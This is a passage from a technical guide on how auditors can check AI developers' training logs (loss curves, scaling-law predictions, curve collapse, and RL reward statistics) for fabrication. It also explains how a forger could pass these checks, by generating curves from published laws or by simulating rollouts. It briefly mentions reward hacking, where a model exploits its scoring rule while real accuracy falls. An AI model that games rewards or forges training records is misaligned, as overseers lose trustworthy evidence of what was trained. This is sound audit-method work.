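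Changes in batch size can imitate changes in the learning rate. A larger batch has less gradient noise, so the noise term shrinks even if the rate stays the same. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) gives a formula for the final loss under a linearly falling rate:

L = L* + D²/(T·η) + η·(G² + X/B)

In this formula B is the batch size, η is the peak rate, T is the number of steps, and the other letters are constants. The batch noise enters as η·X/B, so doubling the batch lowers that part of the loss as much as halving the rate. A genuine curve can therefore drop while the rate is constant because the developer enlarged the batch. Luo and colleagues found that halving or doubling the batch size changed their law's parameters but not its form, so reference runs should use the declared batch size.

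Some new optimisers don't need a falling learning rate. *ScheduleFree+* describes a method that omits the final decay, and cites an argument that it follows the floor of the loss valley without bouncing off the walls. Its loss curve should have no late drop, so a test that requires one would wrongly flag it. With other optimisers, the logged learning rate doesn't reflect the real size of the updates. The one used for *Puro-2B* resets the size of many weight matrices after every step, and its developers apply the multi-power law to an effective learning rate that accounts for the size of the weights. An auditor who puts the logged rate into a law fitted for another optimiser may get a poor match from an honest run.

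Even with a standard optimiser, the law gets less accurate at high learning rates. Luo and colleagues saw the fit worsen when they raised the peak rate from 0.0003 to 0.0004 and then to 0.0006. They also noticed small deviations in long runs. They ignored differences in how the rate changes during warmup.

### The forger has the same formula

Luo and colleagues released their code, so anyone can use their law to generate a loss curve as easily as to check one. A forger who enters the declared schedule gets the late drop, its gradual start and the right final loss without needing to understand why they occur. This takes almost no work if parameters for a similar model have been published.

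A curve made this way might fit the law too well. Real runs deviate from the law by a few thousandths for long stretches, so residuals that are only independent noise are some reason for suspicion. The forger can hide this by adding slow drift, or by adding the residuals from a genuine run with the same schedule. The auditor could then still check the copied noise against the declared batches, but the schedule would no longer help detect the forgery.

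## Consistency with scaling laws

The learning-rate test doesn't check the overall level of the loss, because the auditor fits L₀ and A to the submitted curve. A curve with the right shape could still come from a model half the declared size. The auditor can check the level using scaling laws, which predict the final loss from model size and the amount of training data.

### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted the final losses with the formula

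L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for training it on a limited amount of text. The law gets its popular name from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained to test its predictions.

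Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to 240 of the runs and got

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Suppose a developer declares a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the ratio that makes the best use of computing power. The size term is 0.182 and the data term is 0.175, so the law predicts a final loss of 2.173. If the developer submits a genuine log but misstates the size or the data, the logged loss should differ from this prediction by the amounts in this table.

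| What the developer really trained | Predicted final loss | Difference from the declared run |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 2.173 | 0 |
| 6.3 billion, 140 billion | 2.180 | +0.007 |
| 3.5 billion, 140 billion | 2.223 | +0.049 |
| 14 billion, 140 billion | 2.134 | −0.039 |
| 7 billion, 70 billion | 2.224 | +0.050 |
| 3.5 billion, 350 billion | 2.173 | 0 |

Halving the parameter count changes the loss by 0.049, much more than the few thousandths that separate honest runs with different seeds. A 10% misstatement changes it by only 0.007, too little to detect unless the scaling law is extremely accurate. The auditor also can't tell from the final loss whether the declared parameter count or the declared token count is false, since halving either one has almost the same effect.

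The last row is worse for the auditor because a model half the declared size reaches exactly the predicted loss if it trains on two and a half times as much text. Training takes about 6·N·D arithmetic operations, so this run needs only 25% more compute than the declared one.

The test also gets weaker as models grow, because the size term shrinks. For a model of Chinchilla's size, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, secretly halving the parameters would raise the loss by only 0.022.

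### Why the level depends on more than size

These predictions hold only for data like Chinchilla's. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to runs on C4, a public collection of web text. Its constants predict a loss of 2.219 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.046 higher than the earlier prediction. An auditor who used the wrong set of constants could therefore mistake an honest developer's model for one of half or twice the size. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can't explain the gap, because Hoffmann and colleagues used the same one for both datasets.

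Loss can differ much more between types of text. Chinchilla needs 0.337 bits per byte to encode computer code from GitHub and 1.111 for a set of mathematics problems, so a developer who adds code to the training mixture will probably report a lower loss.

Loss is usually averaged per token, so a tokenizer with longer tokens gives a higher loss even if the text and the quality of the predictions stay the same. If one tokenizer averages 4 bytes per token and another 4.4, a loss of 2.173 with the first corresponds to 2.390 with the second. The difference is more than four times the effect of halving the model's size. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) avoids the problem by not comparing absolute losses between its own 2,048-token vocabulary and GPT-2's.

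Researchers usually correct for token length by converting the loss to bits per byte:

bits per byte = (tokens per byte) × (bits per token)

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that this correction is incomplete. An untrained model with V possible tokens has a loss of log₂ V bits per token. A larger vocabulary raises this loss but splits the text into fewer tokens, and the two effects don't cancel. Untrained models using two published tokenizers, each with 200,000 tokens, differed by 0.88 bits per byte on the same English text. The gap between trained models may be much smaller, but the auditor can't assume it is zero.

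The auditor also can't easily use benchmark scores to check a reported loss. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined models that another researcher had trained with 85 different tokenizers on the same documents. On four benchmarks, the correlation between bits per byte and the score ranged from +0.02 to −0.30.

Architecture adds another ambiguity. Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 80 billion of them for any one token. Putting one number or the other into the Chinchilla formula changes the predicted loss by 0.055, and the formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to models that use all their parameters, doesn't settle which is right. Microsoft's own law, which Bu and colleagues quote, predicts a loss from the amount of compute C:

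L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428·(C/10²²)^(−0.177)

For the compute in the 7-billion-parameter example, this gives 1.17 instead of 2.17. It predicts a weighted average of losses on Microsoft's validation text, so the difference of 1.0 is weak evidence about which models are better.

An honest run that stops before its learning rate has decayed will also end with a loss above the law's prediction. Hoffmann and colleagues found clearly worse results when they set the cosine schedule more than 25% longer than the actual run.

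The auditor can avoid most of these problems by training several small reference models with the declared tokenizer, data mixture, architecture and schedule, then fitting a new law to their losses. If all the models are trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, the loss depends mainly on total compute, which makes the law simpler.

### How far small runs can predict large ones

Reference runs are affordable only if they are much smaller than the run under examination, so the auditor has to extrapolate. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on Hoffmann and colleagues' data. The formula fitted well when the researchers used all the runs, but when they used only smaller runs, its predictions for larger ones got worse as the gap in compute grew.

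Very different scaling laws can fit the same small runs. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the five-constant formula to four published sets of runs by the standard method, which starts searches from thousands of combinations of constants and keeps the best result. They then looked for other constants that fitted at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

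Such large factors correspond to small differences in loss, because the curves are nearly flat at that scale. At Chinchilla's size, 14 times as much compute would lower the loss by about 0.06. But that is still more than twice the 0.022 difference between the declared model and one half its size.

A more thorough search helps only partly. Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits to artificial data that were within 1% of the best possible score but disagreed by a factor of almost 75. They recommend calculating the range of predictions across all near-best fits. An auditor should treat a reported loss as inconsistent only if it falls outside that range by more than the normal variation between runs.

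A reported loss very close to the prediction is not suspicious either. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a family of Romanian-first language models with 160 million to 6 billion parameters. Their validation losses lie within about 0.0006 bits per byte of the fitted scaling curve, which is about the precision at which the developers logged them.

### The Chinchilla confidence interval

The Chinchilla paper's scaling law implies that the best model size is proportional to C^a, where C is the compute and a = β/(α + β). The paper reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for a, which is too narrow to be right.

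Besiroglu and colleagues wanted to check this, but the losses of the individual runs were available only as coloured dots in a figure. They worked out each run's model size and compute from the position of its dot in the PDF, and its loss by matching the dot's colour to the scale beside the plot. The scale had only 256 colours, so they could recover the loss to within about 0.01.

Their fit gave 0.513 for a, with a standard error of 0.018. The corresponding 80% range is about 0.05 wide, or 50 times wider than the published one. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so a range as narrow as the published one would take 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

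The published constants also implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter. This was inconsistent with the ratio of 20 used for Chinchilla, which was in line with the paper's two other methods of estimating it.

The implausible precision here came from an honest programming mistake, unlike the precision that exposed Sanna's psychology data. After Besiroglu and colleagues published their first version, one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors explained that the fitting program had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. This made the quantity it was minimising so small that the program met its stopping rule before it reached the best fit. To estimate the uncertainty, the Chinchilla team had refitted the law to 100 random subsets of the data. Those fits also stopped early, close to where they had started, so they gave nearly identical answers.

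Rounding caused a further error. The paper printed β as 0.28, but a more precise value, 0.2849, was in comments in its source files. For the 7-billion-parameter example, the printed constants predict a loss of 2.184 and the more precise ones predict 2.154. An auditor who copied the constants from the paper would introduce an error more than half as large as the effect of halving the model's size.

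Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, later confirmed the correction with an automatic tool. They recovered 115 runs from a figure in the Chinchilla paper and got a range about 0.045 wide. They could also reproduce the narrow range by starting each refit from the finished fit, a common shortcut. They describe their tool's findings as "candidates, not verdicts".

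The tool could also help auditors who have only a published plot of a loss curve. If the plot is a vector graphic, the file contains the line's coordinates instead of pixels, and the tool can typically recover values to within a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the axis range. On an axis from 2 to 4, the error would be between 0.0002 and 0.002, small enough for a scaling-law test.

### Curve collapse

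The final loss is only one number, and a forger can choose it to fit the law. Curve collapse lets the auditor compare whole curves from models of different sizes. If T is the total number of steps and x is the fraction of the run completed, the normalised loss is

ℓ(x) = (L(xT) − L̂) / (L(T) − L̂)

L̂ is a constant that the researcher subtracts from every loss. Qiu and colleagues set L̂ to the estimated loss of an ideal predictor, while Bergsma and colleagues found that their curves lined up best with L̂ = 0. Every normalised curve ends at 1 by construction, and the curves collapse if they also match everywhere before that.

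The Chinchilla formula explains why they might. Assume that α and β have the same value a, that every model gets k tokens per parameter, and that the learning rate is constant. After a fraction x of the run, a model with N parameters has seen x·k·N tokens, so its loss above E is

A·N^(−a) + B·(x·k·N)^(−a) = N^(−a) · (A + B·k^(−a)·x^(−a))

The model size appears only in the factor N^(−a). Dividing by the final value removes it:

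ℓ(x) = (A + B·k^(−a)·x^(−a)) / (A + B·k^(−a))

The normalised loss halfway through a run is 1.14 for a model of any size, given the C4 constants and 20 tokens per parameter. At 234 tokens per parameter it is 1.08, because a model trained on more data per parameter makes more of its progress early. A falling learning rate changes the shape of the curve, but under suitable conditions the change is the same at every size.

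Bergsma and colleagues identified three such conditions. All the models must be trained with the same number of tokens per parameter, the same shape of learning-rate schedule, and the same optimiser timescale, which measures how long past updates continue to affect the weights.

The timescale comes from weight decay, a setting λ that makes the optimiser shrink the weights slightly at every step. The common optimiser AdamW multiplies them by 1 − η·λ before adding each new update, so an old update fades over roughly 1/(η·λ) steps. As a share of the whole run, the timescale is

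τ = 1 / (η·λ·T)

With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, updates fade over about 10,000 steps. That is a quarter of a 40,000-step run, so τ is 0.25. Bergsma and colleagues trained 610-million-parameter models with various learning rates, weight decays and batch sizes. Runs with the same τ had very similar curves, whichever setting they changed.

An auditor can calculate all three quantities from the developer's declared settings and train a small reference model that matches them. A 700-million-parameter model trained on 14 billion tokens has the same ratio of tokens to parameters as the 7-billion-parameter example but needs only 1% of the compute.

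The reference model may not need the same training data. Bergsma and colleagues compared two groups of models that had similar values of the three quantities but differed in vocabulary, architecture, text length and data mixture, and the two groups' normalised curves still agreed loosely. *Abra* (2026) also reports collapse in image generators, whose curves agreed to within the noise after the first 15% of training.

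Qiu and colleagues, who first described collapse, found the closest agreement in their transformers of 10 to 80 million parameters. They trained some on generated images and others on records of chess games, using several random seeds for each size. With a constant learning rate, the normalised curves of different sizes varied about as much as unnormalised runs of one size with different seeds. When the learning rate fell to zero, the normalised curves varied less than that for up to the last half of training. Qiu and colleagues call this supercollapse, which depends on slow drift cancelling out near the end of a run.

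The normalisation also discards the information an auditor would need to catch a false model size. If a developer trains a model of half the declared size on half the declared data, the normalised curve shouldn't change. If the developer halves only the model, the ratio rises from 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, and the constant-rate formula gives a halfway value of 1.12 instead of 1.14. In the 7-billion-parameter example, that changes the loss by about 0.006. A forger could also stretch the curve of a small run to imitate a large one. Collapse is more useful for finding parts of a curve that someone invented or altered without knowing the right shape.

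### A fault that the raw curve hid

The 1.8-billion-parameter model in which Bergsma and colleagues found a numerical fault belongs to Celerity, a family of five language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size at 20, 80 and 234 tokens per parameter and chose the timescale for each ratio.

In the model's first run with 234 tokens per parameter, the loss began to rise visibly only after 90% of training, and even then only in the smoothed curve. The researchers compared the run with the normalised curve of the 500-million-parameter model and found that the run had started to drift from it at about 60% of training.

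The earlier date pointed to the cause, because the developers had restarted the job on a different allocation of hardware at 60%. A problem at 90% might have come from repeated data late in the run. They repeated the calculation with different batch sizes and traced the fault to the code that computed the loss, which gave wrong results only when the software divided the batch into pieces of certain sizes. After they corrected the code and restarted from a point before the drift, the loss followed the reference curve closely.

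An auditor could look for the same kind of departure to detect that a developer has replaced part of a log. The comparison also works on an unfinished run, whose final loss is unknown. For Celerity, the researchers chose the final loss that best aligned the curve with the smallest model's between 25% and 50% of training. Celerity's fault was an accident in an honest run, but it would have looked much like tampering, and an auditor would have needed the restart records and the code to tell the difference.

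### Honest curves that do not collapse

Many model families with genuine logs don't meet the conditions for collapse. Meta trained the Llama 2 models with different numbers of tokens per parameter and different optimiser timescales, and Bergsma and colleagues found that the models' normalised curves have clearly different shapes. An auditor who expected the curves to match would wrongly flag genuine logs.

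Small mistakes in scaling can have the same effect. When Qiu and colleagues trained larger chess models on slightly more data than the best ratio implied, the final losses were barely worse, but the curves no longer collapsed onto one another. In another experiment, they used the same learning rate for networks of every width instead of adjusting it. The curves then failed to match even for small networks whose final losses were nearly identical to those of correctly adjusted ones. A mismatch may therefore come from poor scaling rather than fabrication.

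Loss spikes also break the pattern, sometimes permanently. In some of Bergsma and colleagues' runs with unusual optimiser settings, the loss jumped early and never returned to the common curve. Late in the longest runs of Celerity's larger models, training loss instead departed from the curve by falling faster than expected, while loss on held-out text fell as expected.

The auditor should therefore check the three conditions before comparing any curves. If the developer's other models don't share the declared settings, the auditor can still train a small model with those settings as a reference. A mismatch between the reported curve and this reference is worth investigating, though bad scaling, a spike or a software fault could explain it.

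### Predicting the whole curve

A scaling law predicts where a curve should end, and collapse predicts its shape. In November 2026, Bu and colleagues combined the two into what they call a universal scaling law:

L(x) = (1 − Φ(x))·L̂ + Φ(x)·(L* + c·C^(−γ))

Φ(x) is the normalised curve that all the models share. The last bracket is an ordinary scaling law for the final loss, with compute C and fitted constants L*, c and γ. The formula reverses the normalisation, using the predicted final loss instead of the real one.

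Bu and colleagues also start measuring x only after the first few hundred steps, because the early part of training doesn't follow the common shape. With this change, a law fitted to models with 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters predicted the curve of a 7-billion-parameter model with an average error of 0.16%, compared with 1.06% for Qiu and colleagues' normalisation and 0.71% for one based on Bergsma and colleagues' approach.

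The error stayed below 0.5% along the whole curve. At a loss of 2.17, 0.5% is about 0.011, less than a quarter of the change from halving the model's size. With reference runs this good, an auditor could probably detect a halving of a 7-billion-parameter model's size, but not a 10% misstatement of it. The forecast for MAI-Base-2 used Microsoft's own law for the final loss. It extrapolated much further, to about 130 times the compute of the smaller models, and came within 0.3% of the actual final loss.

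Prediction errors are larger for other collections of models. Bu and colleagues applied their law to an open set of models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and measured the loss on 11 kinds of text. The average errors ranged from 0.31% to 1.32%, and the largest single error was 6.87%. They recommend models with at least 2 billion parameters when training with 20 tokens per parameter. For the 7-billion-parameter example, one 2-billion-parameter reference run would take about 8% of the original compute instead of 1%, and the auditor would need several runs to predict the final loss.

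The same method works for the sizes of the model's weights, which some developers log alongside the loss. Bu and colleagues found that the overall size of the weights follows its own common curve, with a final value that depends predictably on scale. Different parts of the model can have quite different curves, and the component that assigns tokens to experts fits the pattern poorly. If a developer's log includes these measurements, the auditor can test them against the same reference runs, so a forger would have to match them as well as the loss.

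## Reward curves from reinforcement learning

Developers often calculate a model's reward by counting successes, which limits the values a genuine log can contain. An auditor can check a log against those limits without training any reference models. This check is useful because no scaling law predicts a model's reward as precisely as the Chinchilla formula predicts its loss.

### How software calculates a reward

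At each step, the model generates several responses (rollouts) to each prompt in a batch, such as a maths problem, and the log records their average score. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses 512 prompts per batch and 16 rollouts per prompt, so each point on its reward curve is an average of 8,192 scores. A rollout scores 1 if its final answer is correct and −1 if not.

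The model makes several attempts, called rollouts, at each prompt so that the software can compare them. In GRPO, a popular method, the software subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 12 of 16 rollouts succeed and score 1, while the other 4 score 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout gets 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. The update then makes the correct rollouts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every rollout gets zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

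### The granularity test

With 64 prompts, 16 rollouts each and scores of 0 or 1, the average reward is the number of successes divided by 1,024. To four decimals, 512 successes give 0.5000 and 513 give 0.5010, so an average of 0.5005 cannot occur.

This is the GRIM check from psychology, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) gives the example of a reported average of 5.19 from 28 people who answered a question on a scale from 1 to 7. Their answers must add up to a whole number, but a total of 145 gives an average of 5.18 and 146 gives 5.21, so an average of 5.19 is impossible.

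The test works only if the log has enough decimals. With D decimals, some values are impossible if the average covers fewer than 10^D scores. For 1,024 rollouts, every three-decimal value is possible, but only about one in ten four-decimal values is. A forger who invents ten rewards to four decimals without knowing that some values are impossible has roughly a one in eight billion chance of passing.

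The test also detects edits. Raising a stretch of genuine rewards by 0.01 adds 10.24 successes to each step, so 0.5010 becomes 0.5110, which is an impossible value. The test can also detect a curve copied from another run if that run had a different batch size. With 48 prompts and 16 rollouts each, rewards are multiples of 1/768, and only a third of those are also multiples of 1/1,024, so about two thirds of the steps would fail.

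A failed test doesn't prove fraud. Of the 71 psychology articles that Brown and Heathers could test, 36 contained at least one impossible average. They asked for the data behind 21 of the articles and received it for nine, all of which had at least one reporting error.

The most likely innocent explanation for an impossible average in a training log is a wrong count. For example, a success rate of 0.5005 is impossible with 1,024 rollouts, but if three crash and the software leaves them out, 511 successes out of 1,021 give that rate. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a similar mistake in a dispute over studies of smell and sexual arousal. A critic assumed that each participant had given one whole-number rating, when the score was an average of two or three. Some of the averages that had seemed impossible were possible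 with the right denominator.

Averaging over steps also weakens the test. If the software logs the average of every ten steps, each value covers 10,240 rollouts, so any four-decimal number can occur.

### How much the average should vary

Scores of 0 and 1 also limit how much the average reward can vary between steps. Suppose each batch has m prompts with k rollouts each, and the software draws new prompts at random every time. Let μ be the average chance of success and v the variance of that chance across prompts. The variance of the logged average is then

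v/m + (μ·(1 − μ) − v)/(m·k)

The first term comes from drawing easier or harder prompts, and the second from randomness in individual rollouts. The total is smallest when all prompts are equally hard, because v is then zero. It is largest when the model always solves some prompts and never solves the others, because the 16 rollouts for a prompt then all get the same reward.

The table shows the standard deviation for 64 prompts, 16 rollouts each and an average reward of 0.5.

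| How hard the prompts are | New prompts at each step | Same prompts at each step |
|---|---|---|
| All solved half the time | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| Half solved 20% of the time, half 80% | 0.0395 | 0.0125 |
| Half always solved, half never | 0.0625 | 0 |

An auditor can remove the trend from 200 steps and measure the remaining noise to within about 5%. If the average reward is near 0.5 and the prompts are new at each step, noise of 0.005 is far too small for a raw log. The developer may have smoothed the curve or balanced every batch between easy and hard prompts, and should be able to say which.

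Noise above 0.0625 has innocent explanations too. The formula assumes that the software draws prompts independently, so a run that alternates between batches of maths and batches of code can exceed the limit.

The limits depend on the average reward. At an average of 0.9, the noise must lie between 0.0094 and 0.0375. A forger who adds noise of 0.05 to the whole curve would therefore pass at an average of 0.5 but fail at 0.9. The noise in a reward curve is easier to check than the noise in a loss curve, because the average reward fixes both limits, whereas the batch-noise formula for loss depends on a spread that the auditor has to measure.

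If the prompts stay the same, 0.0156 is the maximum noise rather than the minimum. Validation scores are the most common example. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) tested its models every 100 steps on the same 1,000 problems, with 16 attempts at each, so random variation between attempts could add noise of at most 0.004 to its validation curves.

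### Filtering, partial credit and learned scores

Many developers log something other than a simple average of zeros and ones. Using scores of −1 and 1 makes little difference, since it only doubles the noise and the spacing between possible averages. With 1,024 rollouts, for example, the average is a multiple of 1/512 instead of 1/1,024.

*DAPO*'s software discards prompts that the model always or never solves, because they provide no training signal, and draws new ones until the batch is full. If the software calculates the average reward after filtering, each remaining prompt has between 1 and 15 successes in 16 attempts, so the logged reward must lie between 0.0625 and 0.9375 on a scale from 0 to 1. The curve may also stay nearly flat while the model improves, because the prompts it has mastered drop out.

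Khatri and colleagues discarded such prompts without replacing them, so the number of rollouts that counted changed from step to step. If 41 of 64 prompts remain, with 16 rollouts each, the average reward is a multiple of 1/656. An auditor who doesn't know how many prompts remained can't apply the granularity test properly. Khatri and colleagues also removed problems from later passes through the data once the model had solved them at least 90% of the time. This could make the training reward drop at the start of a pass even if the model had not got worse.

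Partial credit makes the grid of possible averages finer. If every programming task has eight tests and the score is the share passed, the average over 1,024 rollouts is a multiple of 1/8,192. If the number of tests varies between tasks, there may be no useful grid. The upper limit on the noise still holds for any score between 0 and 1, but the lower limit does not, because every rollout could get the same partial score.

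A length penalty has a similar effect. In *DAPO*, a response of up to 16,384 tokens has no penalty. The penalty then grows linearly to −1 at 20,480 tokens, so each extra token adds 1/4,096. Averaging over 8,192 rollouts gives a grid too fine for a six-decimal log to show. The auditor should instead test the correctness score alone, if the software logged it separately.

A learned reward model, a neural network trained to judge responses, can give any number as a score, so the average reward isn't restricted to a grid of values and the noise has no fixed relation to the average. If a judge instead compares pairs of rollouts that both come from the model in training, and the winner scores 1 and the loser 0, the average is always 0.5 however much the model improves.

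### Columns that have to agree

Training software logs much more than the average reward, and some of the other columns follow from it. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely available training program, lists the standard deviation of the rewards over the full batch. For scores of 0 and 1, this is almost exactly

√(μ·(1 − μ))

where μ is now the logged average. An average of 0.9 requires a standard deviation of 0.300. If the log shows 0.200, at least one of the two numbers is wrong or the scores were not all 0 or 1. scrutiny's *DEBIT*, a guide to software for checking published statistics, includes the same test. It gives the example of 20 binary values with a reported mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.18, which is impossible because the standard deviation would have to be about 0.49.

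The auditor has to know which version of the training software the developer used. An older edition of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* defines the same column as the average standard deviation within each group of rollouts. If the model always solves half of its prompts and never solves the rest, the old column shows 0 and the new one shows 0.5. An auditor who applied the new formula to an old log would wrongly flag an honest developer.

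Hugging Face's program also logs the share of rollouts that belong to groups with identical scores. If the average reward is 0.9805, 20 of 1,024 rollouts failed. Each group with mixed scores contains at least one failure, so at most 20 of the 64 groups can be mixed. The other 44 or more groups, at least 68.75% of the total, must have identical scores. A forger who enters a plausible-looking 40% would therefore contradict the reported average reward.

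Response length can be checked even when the reward comes from a learned model. Each step has 1,024 responses, and tokens come in whole numbers, so the average length multiplied by 1,024 must be a whole number. An average of 3,000.2500 tokens is possible, but 3,000.3000 is not. The program also keeps a running total of prompt and response tokens. At each step, that total should rise by 1,024 times the average response length plus the number of prompt tokens, which an auditor with the data can count.

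These checks are most useful against someone who invents each column separately. They don't depend on how well the model learned, so an unusual but genuine run should pass them, provided the auditor understands how the run was logged.

### The shape of a reward curve

A success rate can't exceed 1, so a reward curve based on one must eventually level off. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time studying how it does so, mainly with an 8-billion-parameter model learning to solve maths problems. They fitted the success rate on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve:

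R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For ScaleRL, the recommended recipe, C_mid was 2,542 GPU-hours and B was 1.92. The model would therefore make 79% of its gain by 5,084 GPU-hours and 93% by 10,168.

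The formula can predict the rest of a stable run. The researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and the curve closely matched the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. The formula doesn't describe the first 1,000 steps or so, when the reward rose quickly and almost in a straight line.

Predicting a curve before the run starts is much harder, because ordinary design choices change all three constants.

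| ScaleRL run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, maths | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Longer responses | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Larger batch | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Larger model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |
| Maths and code, code score | 1,675 | 1.09 | 0.615 |

Even a change in numerical precision can change a curve's ceiling. In one of Khatri and colleagues' earlier recipes, calculating the model's output scores in 32 bits raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. An auditor who wanted a reference curve would have to reproduce the developer's recipe in detail, including the starting model and the prompts.

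Researchers also disagree about the formula. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which Meta has used to describe the training of its Muse Spark model. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps of training a 14-billion-parameter model almost equally well, in one run on maths alone and another on maths and code. When training continued to step 350, the maths run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for maths.

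This limits what the auditor can conclude about a forged ending. If someone ran 200 real training steps and made up the results of the next 150, either kind of continuation would look reasonable.

A reward curve that falls can be genuine too. Khatri and colleagues found that training often became unstable when 10% to 15% of responses hit the length limit and were cut off. Performance then fell and didn't recover without intervention. If a log shows such a collapse, the auditor can check whether the share of cut-off responses rose first.

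### Entropy and held-out scores

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It usually falls during reinforcement learning, because the model settles on responses that score well. *No Free Lunch* (2025) quotes a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to this pattern:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

Here R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are fitted constants. As entropy approaches zero, performance approaches a ceiling of b − a. This relationship looks like a ready-made test, since the log often contains both performance and entropy.

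Other experiments suggest that the link between entropy and performance is too loose for that purpose. Khatri and colleagues saw entropy fall in all of their experiments, but two runs with different batch sizes had almost the same entropy at each step even though one performed much better. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy, and that the relation between the two depends heavily on the task. Developers also intervene to keep entropy up, because a fast early drop often leads to worse results (*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, 2025). An auditor should expect entropy to fall in a run without such measures, but steady entropy is weak evidence of fabrication.

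Response length is also hard to predict. It may grow as the model learns to reason at greater length, or shrink under a length penalty. *DAPO* found that one common way of averaging the training objective barely penalized long, repetitive responses, so length and entropy both rose excessively.

The training reward and the model's real ability can also move in opposite directions. Models sometimes learn to exploit the scoring rule instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Milder gaps are common. In Khatri and colleagues' small-batch runs, for example, scores on separate benchmarks stalled early while success on held-out problems from the training set kept improving.

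A forger who wants a tidy record would probably make the reward and the held-out scores rise together. They also rise together in many honest runs, so this pattern does little to distinguish a fabricated run from a real one. The held-out scores are still worth requesting, because an auditor with a checkpoint can repeat the test. With 1,000 problems and 16 attempts at each, the new score should be within about 0.01 of the logged one.

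### How much repeated runs differ

Two honest reinforcement-learning runs can differ by a few percentage points, though the amount varies widely between experiments.

- Khatri and colleagues repeated ScaleRL three times. The fitted ceiling varied by up to 0.015 in either direction, and they adopted 0.02 as their margin of error.
- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports three seeds for each of several set-ups on programming problems. The success rate had a standard deviation of at most about 0.5 percentage points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one.
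- *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares two seeds of one recipe. They differed by no more than 2.1 points on every benchmark except one, a set of hard science questions, where the gap was 4.0 points.

Some measures vary even more. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested how strongly a model's actions depended on its stated reasoning. In three runs that rewarded accuracy, the measured effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so its sign depended on the seed.

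When seeds matter this much, comparing two recipes takes many runs. If the standard deviation between seeds is 5 points, an auditor would need about 16 runs of each recipe to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 5-point difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 99 runs of each.

Final loss varies so little between repeated pretraining runs that halving the model size produces a noticeable difference. In reinforcement learning, a reward difference of 0.02 between a submitted curve and a reference run may be due to chance, and even larger differences may be if the model is small.

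### Whether reward curves are easier to fake

A reward curve faked by drawing a rising line and adding noise will probably be easier to detect than a loss curve faked in a similar way. Its values won't fall on the grid of possible averages, its noise won't shrink as the reward approaches 1, and the other logged columns won't agree with the average.

A forger can avoid all of these mistakes by simulating the rollouts instead of the curve. A program assigns each imaginary prompt a probability of success, raises those probabilities over time, and draws 1,024 zeros and ones at each step. From these draws it calculates the average reward, the standard deviation, and the share of groups in which every rollout gets the same reward. The statistics will be consistent with each other because the program calculates them as real training software would, but from simulated rewards instead of a model's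 rollouts.

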